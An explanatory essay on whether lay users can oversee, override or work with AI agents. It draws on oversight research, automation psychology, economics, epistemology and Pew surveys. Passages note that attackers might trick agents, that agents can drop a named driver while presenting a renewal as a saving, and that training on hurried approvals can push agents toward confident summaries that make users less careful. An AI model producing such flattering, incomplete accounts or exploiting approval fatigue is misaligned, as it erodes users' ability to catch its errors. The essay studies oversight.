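# The knowledge gap between AI experts and ordinary users, and people's ability to override or work with AI in daily life

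## Who is asked to oversee AI systems, and what oversight requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and being able to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research on how people oversee automated machinery in aviation, nuclear power and factories. Operators in these settings usually have training, a defined post and colleagues to call on. With AI, the job has spread to people who have none of these, such as a patient reading a chatbot's advice about a symptom or a household letting software compare its bills and switch suppliers. Often nobody else checks the advice or the new contract before it takes effect, and these users mostly do not know how the software works.

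OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, records an OpenAI product lead giving the same number for its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2026. Far fewer people hand whole jobs over to the software. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese report of OpenAI's September figures, puts ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for long office tasks and for programming, at just over 35 million weekly users, or about three for every hundred people who use ChatGPT.

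### What a person might know, and where the person stands

"Knowing about AI" can mean several things, and in practice people can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Knowledge of how AI works covers how developers build a system and how it tends to fail. Someone with this knowledge expects a language model to produce a fluent false statement now and then. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, such as medicine or bookkeeping. AI fluency is practical skill in directing an AI tool and checking its output, for instance by asking where a figure came from and then opening the source.

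The term "lay user" here means someone who uses an AI system without training in how developers build such systems or how the systems fail. This includes experts in other fields, such as a cardiologist with thirty years of experience who does not know why a diagnostic program misreads a certain kind of scan. A machine-learning engineer might know why but be unable to read the scan.

Organisations can divide the knowledge that oversight requires among several people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where one person monitors a system's technical behaviour across many cases while clinicians judge individual outputs, and neither could do the other's job.

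People can know a subject well and still struggle to oversee an AI system that works in it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that grades student tests. Participants received 82 answers with the system's marks, a model solution on paper, and 20 minutes to find the errors, which is under 15 seconds an answer. They had the right subject knowledge but lacked a workable way to do the job. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, participants wanted a clearer idea of their own role, what the system was good at, and how it arrived at a mark. Four workshops cannot establish how common the problem is.

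People also have different roles in relation to an AI system. A user operates the system. An affected person is someone the system helps make decisions about, such as a job applicant it ranks or a tenant it screens, and usually does not operate it. The applicant may be the only one who knows that the system has misread her employment history, but she cannot correct the error in the system herself.

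The person who oversees an AI system may not be the person who uses it. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while trained staff monitor the conversation for signs of danger. European law requires some form of human oversight for high-risk systems. With a consumer product at home, the user and the overseer are usually the same person.

### Supervising, overriding and working together

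Supervising a system means overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, which is observing a system's behaviour against some benchmark, and intervening, which may mean correcting an output, halting a process or passing the decision to someone else. Overriding is narrower and means rejecting, reversing or replacing a system's output or action.

They also distinguish three things oversight might achieve, each harder than the one before. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to notice a bad output that the system presents like any other. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and steps in when it is wrong, and at best the two together do better than either would alone. Only synergy should count as "collaborating" with AI, since a person who approves everything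 or redoes everything by hand is not collaborating.

People sometimes accept an AI system's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, and sometimes override it when it is correct. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to something else. After a long period without mishap, this inattention can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

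Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. By that definition, glancing at a phone before pressing "approve" is not oversight. In a looser sense, anyone who in practice has the job of catching a system's errors is overseeing it, including lay users, whether or not anybody has prepared them.

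### Agents and approval prompts

When a chatbot gives bad advice, the user still has to act on it before anything happens. An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, such as browsing, sending email or making payments, so an error can take effect before anyone has seen it.

OpenAI had offered agents to consumers before, but in the autumn of 2026 both Meta and OpenAI released agents that keep working between conversations. Meta launched Muse on September 8 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents it calls dots. Each dot works on a separate machine in the cloud, with a web browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On personal accounts, dots at first required a subscription starting at $100 a month, but on December 2 OpenAI opened them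 to its $20 plan worldwide. Subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature in ChatGPT, and OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

The advertised uses are household tasks. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

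That last step is an approval prompt, in which an agent asks the user's permission before acting. Approval prompts predate dots. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier agent, Operator, stated that it should ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Futurism pointed out that the user has to make sure the agent is not getting things wrong before giving it any real power, which undercuts the promise of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. An approval prompt makes the user an overseer for a few seconds at a time, and whether that does any good depends on the user.

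### Four conditions, and a car insurance renewal

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, offer the most explicit account of what an overseer needs. They start from the purpose. If oversight exists to reduce risk, then one can ask what must be true of a person for that person to reduce a risk reliably. Their answer is that someone is effective in oversight if and only if four conditions hold:

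- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would do.
- **Causal power:** the person can change the system's behaviour or its effects.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

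An invented case shows how each of these can be missing. A woman has asked an AI agent to renew her household's car insurance. The current policy costs £620, has an excess of £250 (the part of any claim that the policyholder pays), and covers her, her husband and their nineteen-year-old son. It expires at midnight on Friday. On Thursday, an approval prompt appears on her phone with a different insurer's name, a price of £540, a saving of £80, and two buttons, "approve" and "decline".

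Everything in the prompt is true. But the new policy has an excess of £750 and leaves out the son, and the agent copied the annual mileage from last year's form, before she changed jobs and began driving twice as far. If she approves, she does so without epistemic access. Domain expertise in insurance would have led her to check the excess and the list of drivers. Knowledge of how AI works might have made her wonder where the mileage came from. With AI fluency, she would have told the agent to compare the two policies and mark every difference. She also needs to know what "decline" does. Declining is safe if the old policy renews automatically, but if it lapses, declining on Thursday and forgetting about it leaves the family with an uninsured car on Saturday.

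If she presses "approve", she will probably be pleased, because the chore is done and she has saved £80. An invisible failure is an exchange with an AI tool that seems to end well but misses what the user needed. This one could go unnoticed until the son has an accident.

Now suppose she knows about the excess and the missing driver, but some weeks ago she gave the agent standing permission to complete any renewal under £600, and it bought the policy overnight. The pause button works, but pausing the agent doesn't cancel a contract with an insurer. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to let a person make a difference, such as a broken stop button. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. If she can cancel by telephoning the insurer, she does have causal power, even though it means paying a £50 fee and spending an afternoon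 on it.

In their account, self-control depends mostly on circumstances, not character. It can be undermined by severe lack of sleep, or by a job monitoring self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. The woman might see the prompt at the end of a night shift, after fourteen others that day that were fine. Time pressure can also take away epistemic access, since she may have no chance to read the policy if the quoted price expires in ten minutes. If the window is short enough, she cannot respond at all.

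The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook in a household, where people assume that everyone has the same interests. Suppose the account belongs to the husband, who pays the premium and hardly drives. He reads the new policy properly, sees that it is cheaper because his son's name has gone, and approves it. He had the knowledge, the power and a clear head, but he put the saving ahead of his son's cover. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where the same manager must guard against unfairness and also pick the candidates the system scores highest.

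If the old insurer used an AI system to set its price, the family members are also affected persons with respect to that system. They could not inspect or change the insurer's calculation, even if all four conditions held for their own agent.

### How far the account reaches

Sterz and colleagues support these conditions with argument rather than measurement. They leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions program call for different amounts of knowledge and control, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They do not try to settle how much is enough in a given case, which is the question that matters most for a lay user. Their account requires someone renewing an insurance policy to know enough to recognise the risk and which action would avert it, but not to understand neural networks.

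Some experimental evidence suggests that two of the conditions are linked in people's minds. In the study reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt a weaker causal link to the crash, than those who had one. Because these are reports of feelings, they do not establish that the first group knew less, but they give designers reason to doubt that more information will make up for the lack of a real choice.

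The account also affects who can be blamed, because Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as knowledge, power and self-control together, and an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By this definition, the woman who approved the £540 policy in ignorance is not morally responsible for her son's lack of cover, even though she pressed the button. Many people will resist this, because she could have opened the policy document and read it. The definition as worded depends on what she knows, not on what she could have found out, and disputes over approval prompts are mostly about that difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

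### The checking that falls to the user

OpenAI's notices give users much of the responsibility for overseeing its dot agents. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what the agent may do alone, reviews its work, and can pause it at any time. The launch page, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "You're always in control". *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a warning about an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. He said bad actors might trick users' agents in ways the company could not predict, and recommended giving an agent the minimum access that a task requires.

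This advice is sensible, but following it requires some of the knowledge that lay users lack. To give an agent only the access it needs to renew an insurance policy, a user has to know whether it needs the whole mailbox or only last year's policy, and what a stranger's email could make it do if it can read every message. Permissions, approvals and a pause button give users causal power, but users still need the understanding, attention and motive to use it.

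A household also sees only its own cases, so even a careful one can't learn some things about how an AI system behaves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone studies a system's behaviour over many cases and redesigns or retrains it. Suppose the agent drops a named driver in one renewal out of fifty. Most families would see no error, and those affected would take it for a one-off if they noticed it. A provider with records of several thousand renewals could quickly find the pattern.

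## Arguments about whether non-experts can keep control

Industrial psychologists encountered a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. By the early 1980s, computers had taken over much of the normal running of plants in the process industries. Operators who had once controlled a plant by hand now watched instruments and waited for something to go wrong, and they struggled even though they had training and colleagues.

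### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they cannot automate, often with little support. These tasks are mostly watching for failures and taking over when one happens. Operators also have to cope with the designers' own mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble.

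Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process before they take over. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for it. An emergency allows no such time, and it calls for more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

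Monitoring a computer is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. However hard they try, operators also face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because the owners installed the computer to do the job better than the operator and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to say which of them to accept.

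Her remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines whose failures are obvious. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she adds, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where this is less efficient. But simulators cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. Operators of very reliable systems also get the least practice, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

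Not all of this applies to ordinary users. A person who could never interpret a blood test loses no skill when a chatbot does it. But someone who used to compare insurance policies every year and now leaves it to an agent is in the operator's position, and someone who grows up with agents may never learn to compare policies at all. Bainbridge reports a similar worry about automated plants, where the first operators relied on skills from their years of manual work that later generations would not have.

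The half-hour limit on attention applies less directly, because an approval prompt alerts the user when there is something to decide. The operator's log is a closer parallel, since people can press "approve" without thinking, just as they can copy down a pressure reading without taking it in. Households also tend to have more time. The woman with the insurance renewal, for example, has from Thursday until midnight on Friday, and Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed.

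Her "impossible task" is also easier when the user has information that the system lacks. The woman cannot rework an insurer's calculation of risk, but she knows who drives the car, and she needs no expertise to compare the policy's list of drivers with her own family. The argument is much stronger when people consult a system because they don't know the answer, as when someone asks whether a lump needs a doctor's attention.

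### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this reasoning to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests to other programs faster than anyone can review them. It also asks for permission so often that the user stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The user does less of the underlying work and becomes worse at recognising when it has gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies reporting lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who use automated systems for long periods.

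Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that has no counterpart in Bainbridge's control room. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose tired users approve things quickly, and a developer counts each approval as a success. Training will then favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make later users less careful, and those users' approvals go back into training. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is a poor measure of whether the action was right. They present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed product.

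Their slogan conflates two effects with different causes. Approval fatigue comes from overseeing the work, and rest can relieve it. Skill loss comes from handing the work over, so it would also affect someone who never checked anything, and rest would not restore the skill. A person who checks results carefully might even keep some skill that a careless user loses.

The evidence also comes largely from people unlike household users. It includes accounts by programmers who supervise coding agents, and early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These are reasons for concern, but they do not establish that people who let an agent do their shopping become worse at supervising it.

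One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests authority to act, often partway through a multi-step plan. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations help, but reading them takes attention, which heavy use wears down, and the explanation may itself be wrong. A third objection is that developers will eventually align agents so well with what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. They answer that training agents on users' preferences reproduces users' weaknesses, including a liking for fluent and agreeable answers. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on preference ratings alone, but it applies less to other ways of making agents reliable.

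Many of their remedies assume an employer who can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and choose overseers who gain nothing from approving. A household has no relief staff, and the person who approves a cheaper policy is often the one who saves the money. Other remedies would fit a consumer product. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it recommends anything, or group related actions into a single review. If the insurance agent had asked "who needs to be covered?" before showing a price, the woman would probably have noticed that her son was missing. Companies may hesitate to add such steps because early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

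### Learning about AI and choosing a product

Public information might make up for some of what people do not learn through use, but it may help some people more than others. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when the media carry more information about a topic, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster, so the gap between them and everyone else tends to grow. They called this the knowledge gap hypothesis and measured status by education. They reasoned that better-educated people read more easily, already know more about the topic, discuss it with more people and seek out more news about it. Newspapers, which carried most of the science news, also wrote for these readers and tended to drop a subject once it was no longer new.

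American polls fitted the prediction. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of people who expected humans to reach the moon rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, and reached 38% among those with only a grade-school education. Tichenor and colleagues treated this belief as a sign of knowledge and acknowledged that schooling and the population had also changed over those years.

In 1959, after a week-long newspaper strike in one community, college-educated residents averaged 0.44 more correct answers than high-school-educated residents on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby community that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. The hypothesis predicts a smaller difference where the paper had stopped, but the communities also differed in size, industry and wealth, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

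To test this more directly, researchers interviewed 600 people in Minneapolis and St Paul and asked them to read science articles. In all four comparisons, education was more closely related to understanding when the topic had already received heavy publicity. However, the correlations were weak, between 0.03 and 0.28, and the difference made by publicity was not statistically significant for the first article each person read.

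If the hypothesis applies to AI, a campaign about chatbots' mistakes could teach everyone something and still leave less educated people further behind. That would be unfair, but it need not stop anyone from overseeing a system, because an overseer needs to know enough for the task, not as much as other people know. A person's level of education is also different from their knowledge of AI.

A more serious worry is that the lesson will soon be out of date. Tichenor and colleagues observed that coverage tends to fade before the gap closes, and that new scientific findings make earlier news obsolete. Advice on spotting one model's errors may be useless for its successor. But Tichenor and colleagues limited their hypothesis to news of general interest and excluded subjects such as sport and lawn care, which particular audiences follow for their own reasons. People may learn to use AI well much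 as they learn gardening, by doing it. They also suggested that television might narrow gaps, since watching it depended less on education. A chatbot that explains things in plain words might do the same, if its explanations are right.

People could manage with less knowledge of AI if they could tell a good product from a bad one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses the used-car market to examine what happens when buyers can't. The seller knows whether a car is good, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars then have little reason to sell, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

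In his numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so both could gain from a sale. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, the better of these cars leave the market too, and the average car is then worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

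The market for AI products has not collapsed, perhaps partly because software costs little to copy. Unlike the owner of a good car, a company with a good AI system has no reason to withdraw it from sale. The harm is more likely to come earlier, when companies decide what to improve. Customers notice speed and fluent writing, but few can tell whether a system makes an error in one case out of fifty or one out of five hundred, so a company earns little by reducing such errors.

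The seller of an AI product may not know how good it is either. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, let alone test it. For some household tasks, neither the company nor the customer knows how often the agent fails.

Akerlof describes several institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance. Guarantees transfer the risk to the seller. Licences certify a minimum level of skill. Brand names let dissatisfied customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, but this only works if customers discover that something went wrong. The woman who saved £80 on her insurance might instead recommend the agent to her friends.

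In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market in which participants could make decisions themselves or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Over ten rounds, participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Participants without information about the systems' quality delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. Others saw each system's accuracy score, which was only part of the information about its quality. The scores helped them avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of such systems, but helped less when poor systems dominated the market.

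This is encouraging because reading an accuracy score requires no knowledge of how AI works. But the experimenters supplied honest scores, while a real company can choose which tests to advertise. Even participants who saw full details of quality delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may partly explain this.

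### Control without expert knowledge

Most drivers cannot explain how a gearbox works, and most people who take medicine know little pharmacology. They seem to manage, which suggests that non-experts could also manage AI. However, cars and medicines are under control for different reasons.

A driver who turns the wheel sees at once whether the car has turned. Drivers have also taken lessons and passed a test, so the example shows that people can control a car without an engineer's knowledge but still need some training, something like AI fluency. A patient often cannot tell whether a pill is working and can do little more than take it or refuse it. The safeguards come from other people, including those who ran the trials, the regulator who approved the drug and the doctor who chose the dose.

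Some devices combine the two kinds of protection. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes pumps that let hospital patients give themselves pain relief by squeezing a trigger. A lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses, and a limit on the total over one to four hours, prevent an overdose. Shneiderman also proposes a more advanced design, in which sensors and machine learning would help choose the dose and a control centre would monitor hundreds of pumps. The patient decides when to request pain relief, because only the patient can judge how much it hurts.

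An AI product with one purpose, visible results and tested limits could work in much the same way. A general-purpose agent is harder to fit into this scheme because it has no list of approved uses, its behaviour can change when the company updates the model, and its mistakes can look like successes. Simple limits may also miss the danger. For example, a £600 spending limit would not block the woman's £540 policy.

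Shneiderman uses the pumps to argue that automation and human control are separate quantities, and that good design can often provide a lot of both. His view differs from the ten-level scale that engineers often use to rank automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in 1978. On that scale, any gain in automation reduces human control. People make every decision at the bottom level, and the computer acts alone and ignores them at the top. An approval prompt is level five, where the computer acts if the human agrees.

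A phone camera, for example, adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. The user still sees a preview and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. He recommends that designers keep important information in view, confirm each action and make actions easy to reverse. He contrasts this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that its automatic control system, MCAS, could not fail. They left it out of the manual and pilots were not trained to override it, so professional skill was little help to pilots who did not know it existed.

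The camera is a favourable example because its user can judge a picture at a glance and easily take another. People in a lift can also express everything they want by pressing one button. But the woman renewing her insurance wants several things that she would not think to mention, such as continued cover for her son, and she has to read a long document to find out whether she got them. Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that combining high automation with high control was still a research problem for complex and poorly understood tasks. He also left open how people would stay vigilant and keep their skills. His argument shows that automation does not always reduce control, but we cannot use it to determine how much control people have over a particular agent.

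More human control is not always better. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates his framework, warns that too much automation and too much human control each have their own risks. Nobody could decide when to inflate an airbag during a crash, so the protection has to come from design and testing beforehand.

Shneiderman's optimism is easier to reconcile with Bainbridge's pessimism if we consider what happens after a failure. People stuck in a lift press the alarm and wait for an engineer, whereas Bainbridge's operators may have to keep a dangerous process stable by hand. She too recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A lay user can therefore cope with a system that stops safely and leaves time to find help. Some household tasks allow this, but an agent that stops halfway through booking a holiday may leave a family with flights and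 nowhere to stay.

### Trusting what one cannot check

People who use lifts and medicines depend on experts whose work they cannot check. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this can be rational. If you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you could never understand the evidence. Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

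Hardwig thinks it would be irrational for laypeople to overrule someone they accept as an expert, but he allows exceptions. They may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, laypeople may have to suspend judgement.

This supports people who want to use AI without understanding it, but gives them little reason to override it. It also leaves open whether an AI system counts as an expert. Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. A doctor's advice about a dose may rest on clinical trials, while a chatbot's might rest on the same trials, on a forum post, or on nothing. Users have better grounds to trust a chatbot that somebody has tested on similar questions, because the chain then ends with the testers' evidence. A company that earns money when its agent recommends a particular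 insurer would fall under his exception for interested experts. His argument covers only claims that can have evidence, so no expert can overrule the woman about what she wants from her insurance.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks novices can do better than trust blindly. Faced with two experts who disagree, a novice can consider:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
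- their credentials and what other experts think of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice who cannot follow two experts' arguments may still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman cautions that a quick and polished reply is weaker evidence, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is. A polished reply from a chatbot is close to useless as evidence, because chatbots write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

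A second chatbot may not give a user an independent opinion, because two AI models trained on much of the same text may repeat the same mistake. Goldman gives the similar example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement should not impress anyone. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about opinions that are not independent is not true in general, although he agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. Agreement between chatbots may still be some evidence that an answer is right, but a user cannot easily tell how much.

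Track records look more useful, because an AI system answers many similar questions and testers can count its mistakes. Users can also collect some evidence themselves. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check now or later. Anyone can read an insurance policy to see whether it covers a particular driver, but few people can tell whether its price fairly reflects the risk. A system that does well on the claims people can check may do badly on those they can't. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical, and doubts that novices can reliably reach better justified judgements by assessing rival experts.

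### When overriding helps

All these arguments bear on whether a person who intervenes will correct more errors than they introduce. A simple formula shows what this depends on. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose a system is right with probability *p*. When it is wrong, the user rejects its answer with probability *h*, and then finds the correct answer with probability *r*. When it is right, the user rejects its answer with probability *f*. Assume that every right answer the user rejects ends up replaced by a wrong one. The user then repairs a share (1 − *p*)*hr* of all answers and spoils a share *pf*, so the change in accuracy is:

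**(1 − *p*)*hr* − *pf***

Take a user who notices half of the system's errors (*h* = 0.5), always corrects the errors they notice (*r* = 1), and wrongly rejects one right answer in twenty (*f* = 0.05). Out of 10,000 answers:

| The system alone is right | Errors the user repairs | Right answers the user spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 95% of the time | 250 | 475 | 92.75% |

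The same person's overrides improve the weaker system's results and make the better one's worse. Overriding helps only while *p*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *hr*/*f*, where *p* is the share of answers the system gets right, *hr* is the share of its errors that the user corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the user spoils. Here *hr*/*f* is 10, so overriding does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 91% of the time, because a more accurate system leaves users fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

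Users must also be able to correct the errors they notice. If this user could correct only 40% of them, they would gain nothing even with the system that is right 80% of the time. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate makes results worse whenever the system is right more than half the time.

Lay users may be much better at this for some questions than for others. When the woman checks whether the policy includes her son, she might catch nine errors in ten and wrongly reject only one right answer in two hundred. Her overrides would then help as long as the system was right less than about 99.4% of the time. She might do little better than guess when judging whether the price is fair, so she should check the drivers and leave most of the pricing to someone else. Institutions can look for errors that individuals rarely catch by examining many cases, which is part of what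 the policy scholar Ben Green recommends for algorithms in government.

The formula treats the user's abilities as fixed. If Bainbridge and Mitchell et al. are right, *h* and *r* fall as people hand over more of the work, and *h* may fall fastest with reliable systems because people stop checking their output. Users also seldom know any of the four numbers in their own case.

It also omits how much harm different errors do. With the system that is right 95% of the time, the user changes 1.9 right answers to wrong ones for every error they correct. Overriding is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as wrongly changing a right answer. Declining a good policy might cost the family £80, whereas a crash while their uninsured son is driving could cost them their savings. Someone in that position should accept many false alarms, though the time spent checking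 also counts.

The formula also gives no weight to deciding for oneself. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them. Shneiderman reserves a place for activities that people want to do themselves, such as baking and playing the piano. Someone may want to choose their own doctor, or write their own letter to a friend, even if an AI system would on average do it better. The formula would count their override as a loss of accuracy, but they may have good reason for it.

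## Expert forecasts and surveys of the public

Few users know how often they catch an AI system's mistakes, but they can say how much control they feel they have over AI and how much they want. Pollsters have asked the American public and AI experts both questions. Experts have also predicted how much control people will keep.

### A forecast for 2035

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI systems would, by 2035, "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions about their own lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56% of the 540 respondents said no and 44% said yes.

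Many who answered no said the systems' owners have little reason to give individuals more control. Christopher Savage, an expert on regulation, accepted that a good system could in theory help people decide in their own interest, but he expected most systems to come from organisations that would rather steer people's decisions. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, thought the real issue was which humans are in control, whether they understand what their systems do, and whether they have to answer for failures.

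Convenience was another common reason. Heather Roff of the Brookings Institution wrote that most users are not fluent in AI and don't much care how it works, so they trust it too much and fail to see when they need to step in. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but hardly ever do.

Others thought AI was too complex and changing too fast for users to assert themselves. Kathryn Bouskill, an anthropologist at the RAND Corporation, described a "huge chasm between the public and AI developers" and wrote that people have little idea how AI systems are built, controlled or fixed. Alan Mutter, a former Silicon Valley chief executive, could not see how the public would control AI systems when most people won't know who built them or what information they rely on.

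Among those who answered yes, some expected laws, social norms and better digital skills to catch up with the technology, as they had in the past. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade governments would set high standards for human oversight and shut down systems that fell short. Some expected competition to protect customers' control, because companies that took it away would lose their trust. Akerlof's used-car example suggests that competition may not be enough, since it rewards only what customers can notice.

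A third group of optimists expected people to have more control in some parts of life and less in others. Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist, found it hard to imagine people giving up their agency, and expected them to exercise it in new places and ways. Jon Lebkowsky, who runs a digital consultancy, thought people might let a machine choose their cosmetics but would not wholly hand over decisions about life and health.

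The respondents' reasons are more useful than the percentages. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, who could share the link with others. Respondents then chose for themselves whether to take part. Of those who gave details about themselves, 73% were in North America, 37% were professors or teachers, and only 7% were technology developers or administrators. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of what experts in general believed, and the result would have been a tie if about 32 of the 540 respondents had switched sides. Respondents also had no middle option, although many expected both gains and losses. The 44% is not quite a forecast either, because the organisers describe these people as those who "hope or expect" that designs will allow control. In Elon University's web edition, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the organisers acknowledge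 that the numbers alone are an inadequate summary and that they asked the question to draw out people's thinking.

The question also covered how systems would be designed but not people's ability to control them, or, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, causal power but not epistemic access. Several respondents seem to have answered a different question. Jones's example was search defaults, which users can easily change but don't, yet his comment appears among the reasons for answering no. Rotenberg's laws could likewise require companies to build in oversight without making anybody good at it.

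### How much control people feel they have

Pew later asked people about the present. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States, and their answers represent only the experts who replied.

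| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feel they have a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI plays a part in their lives | 14% | 23% |
| Feel they have little or no such control | 59% | 46% |
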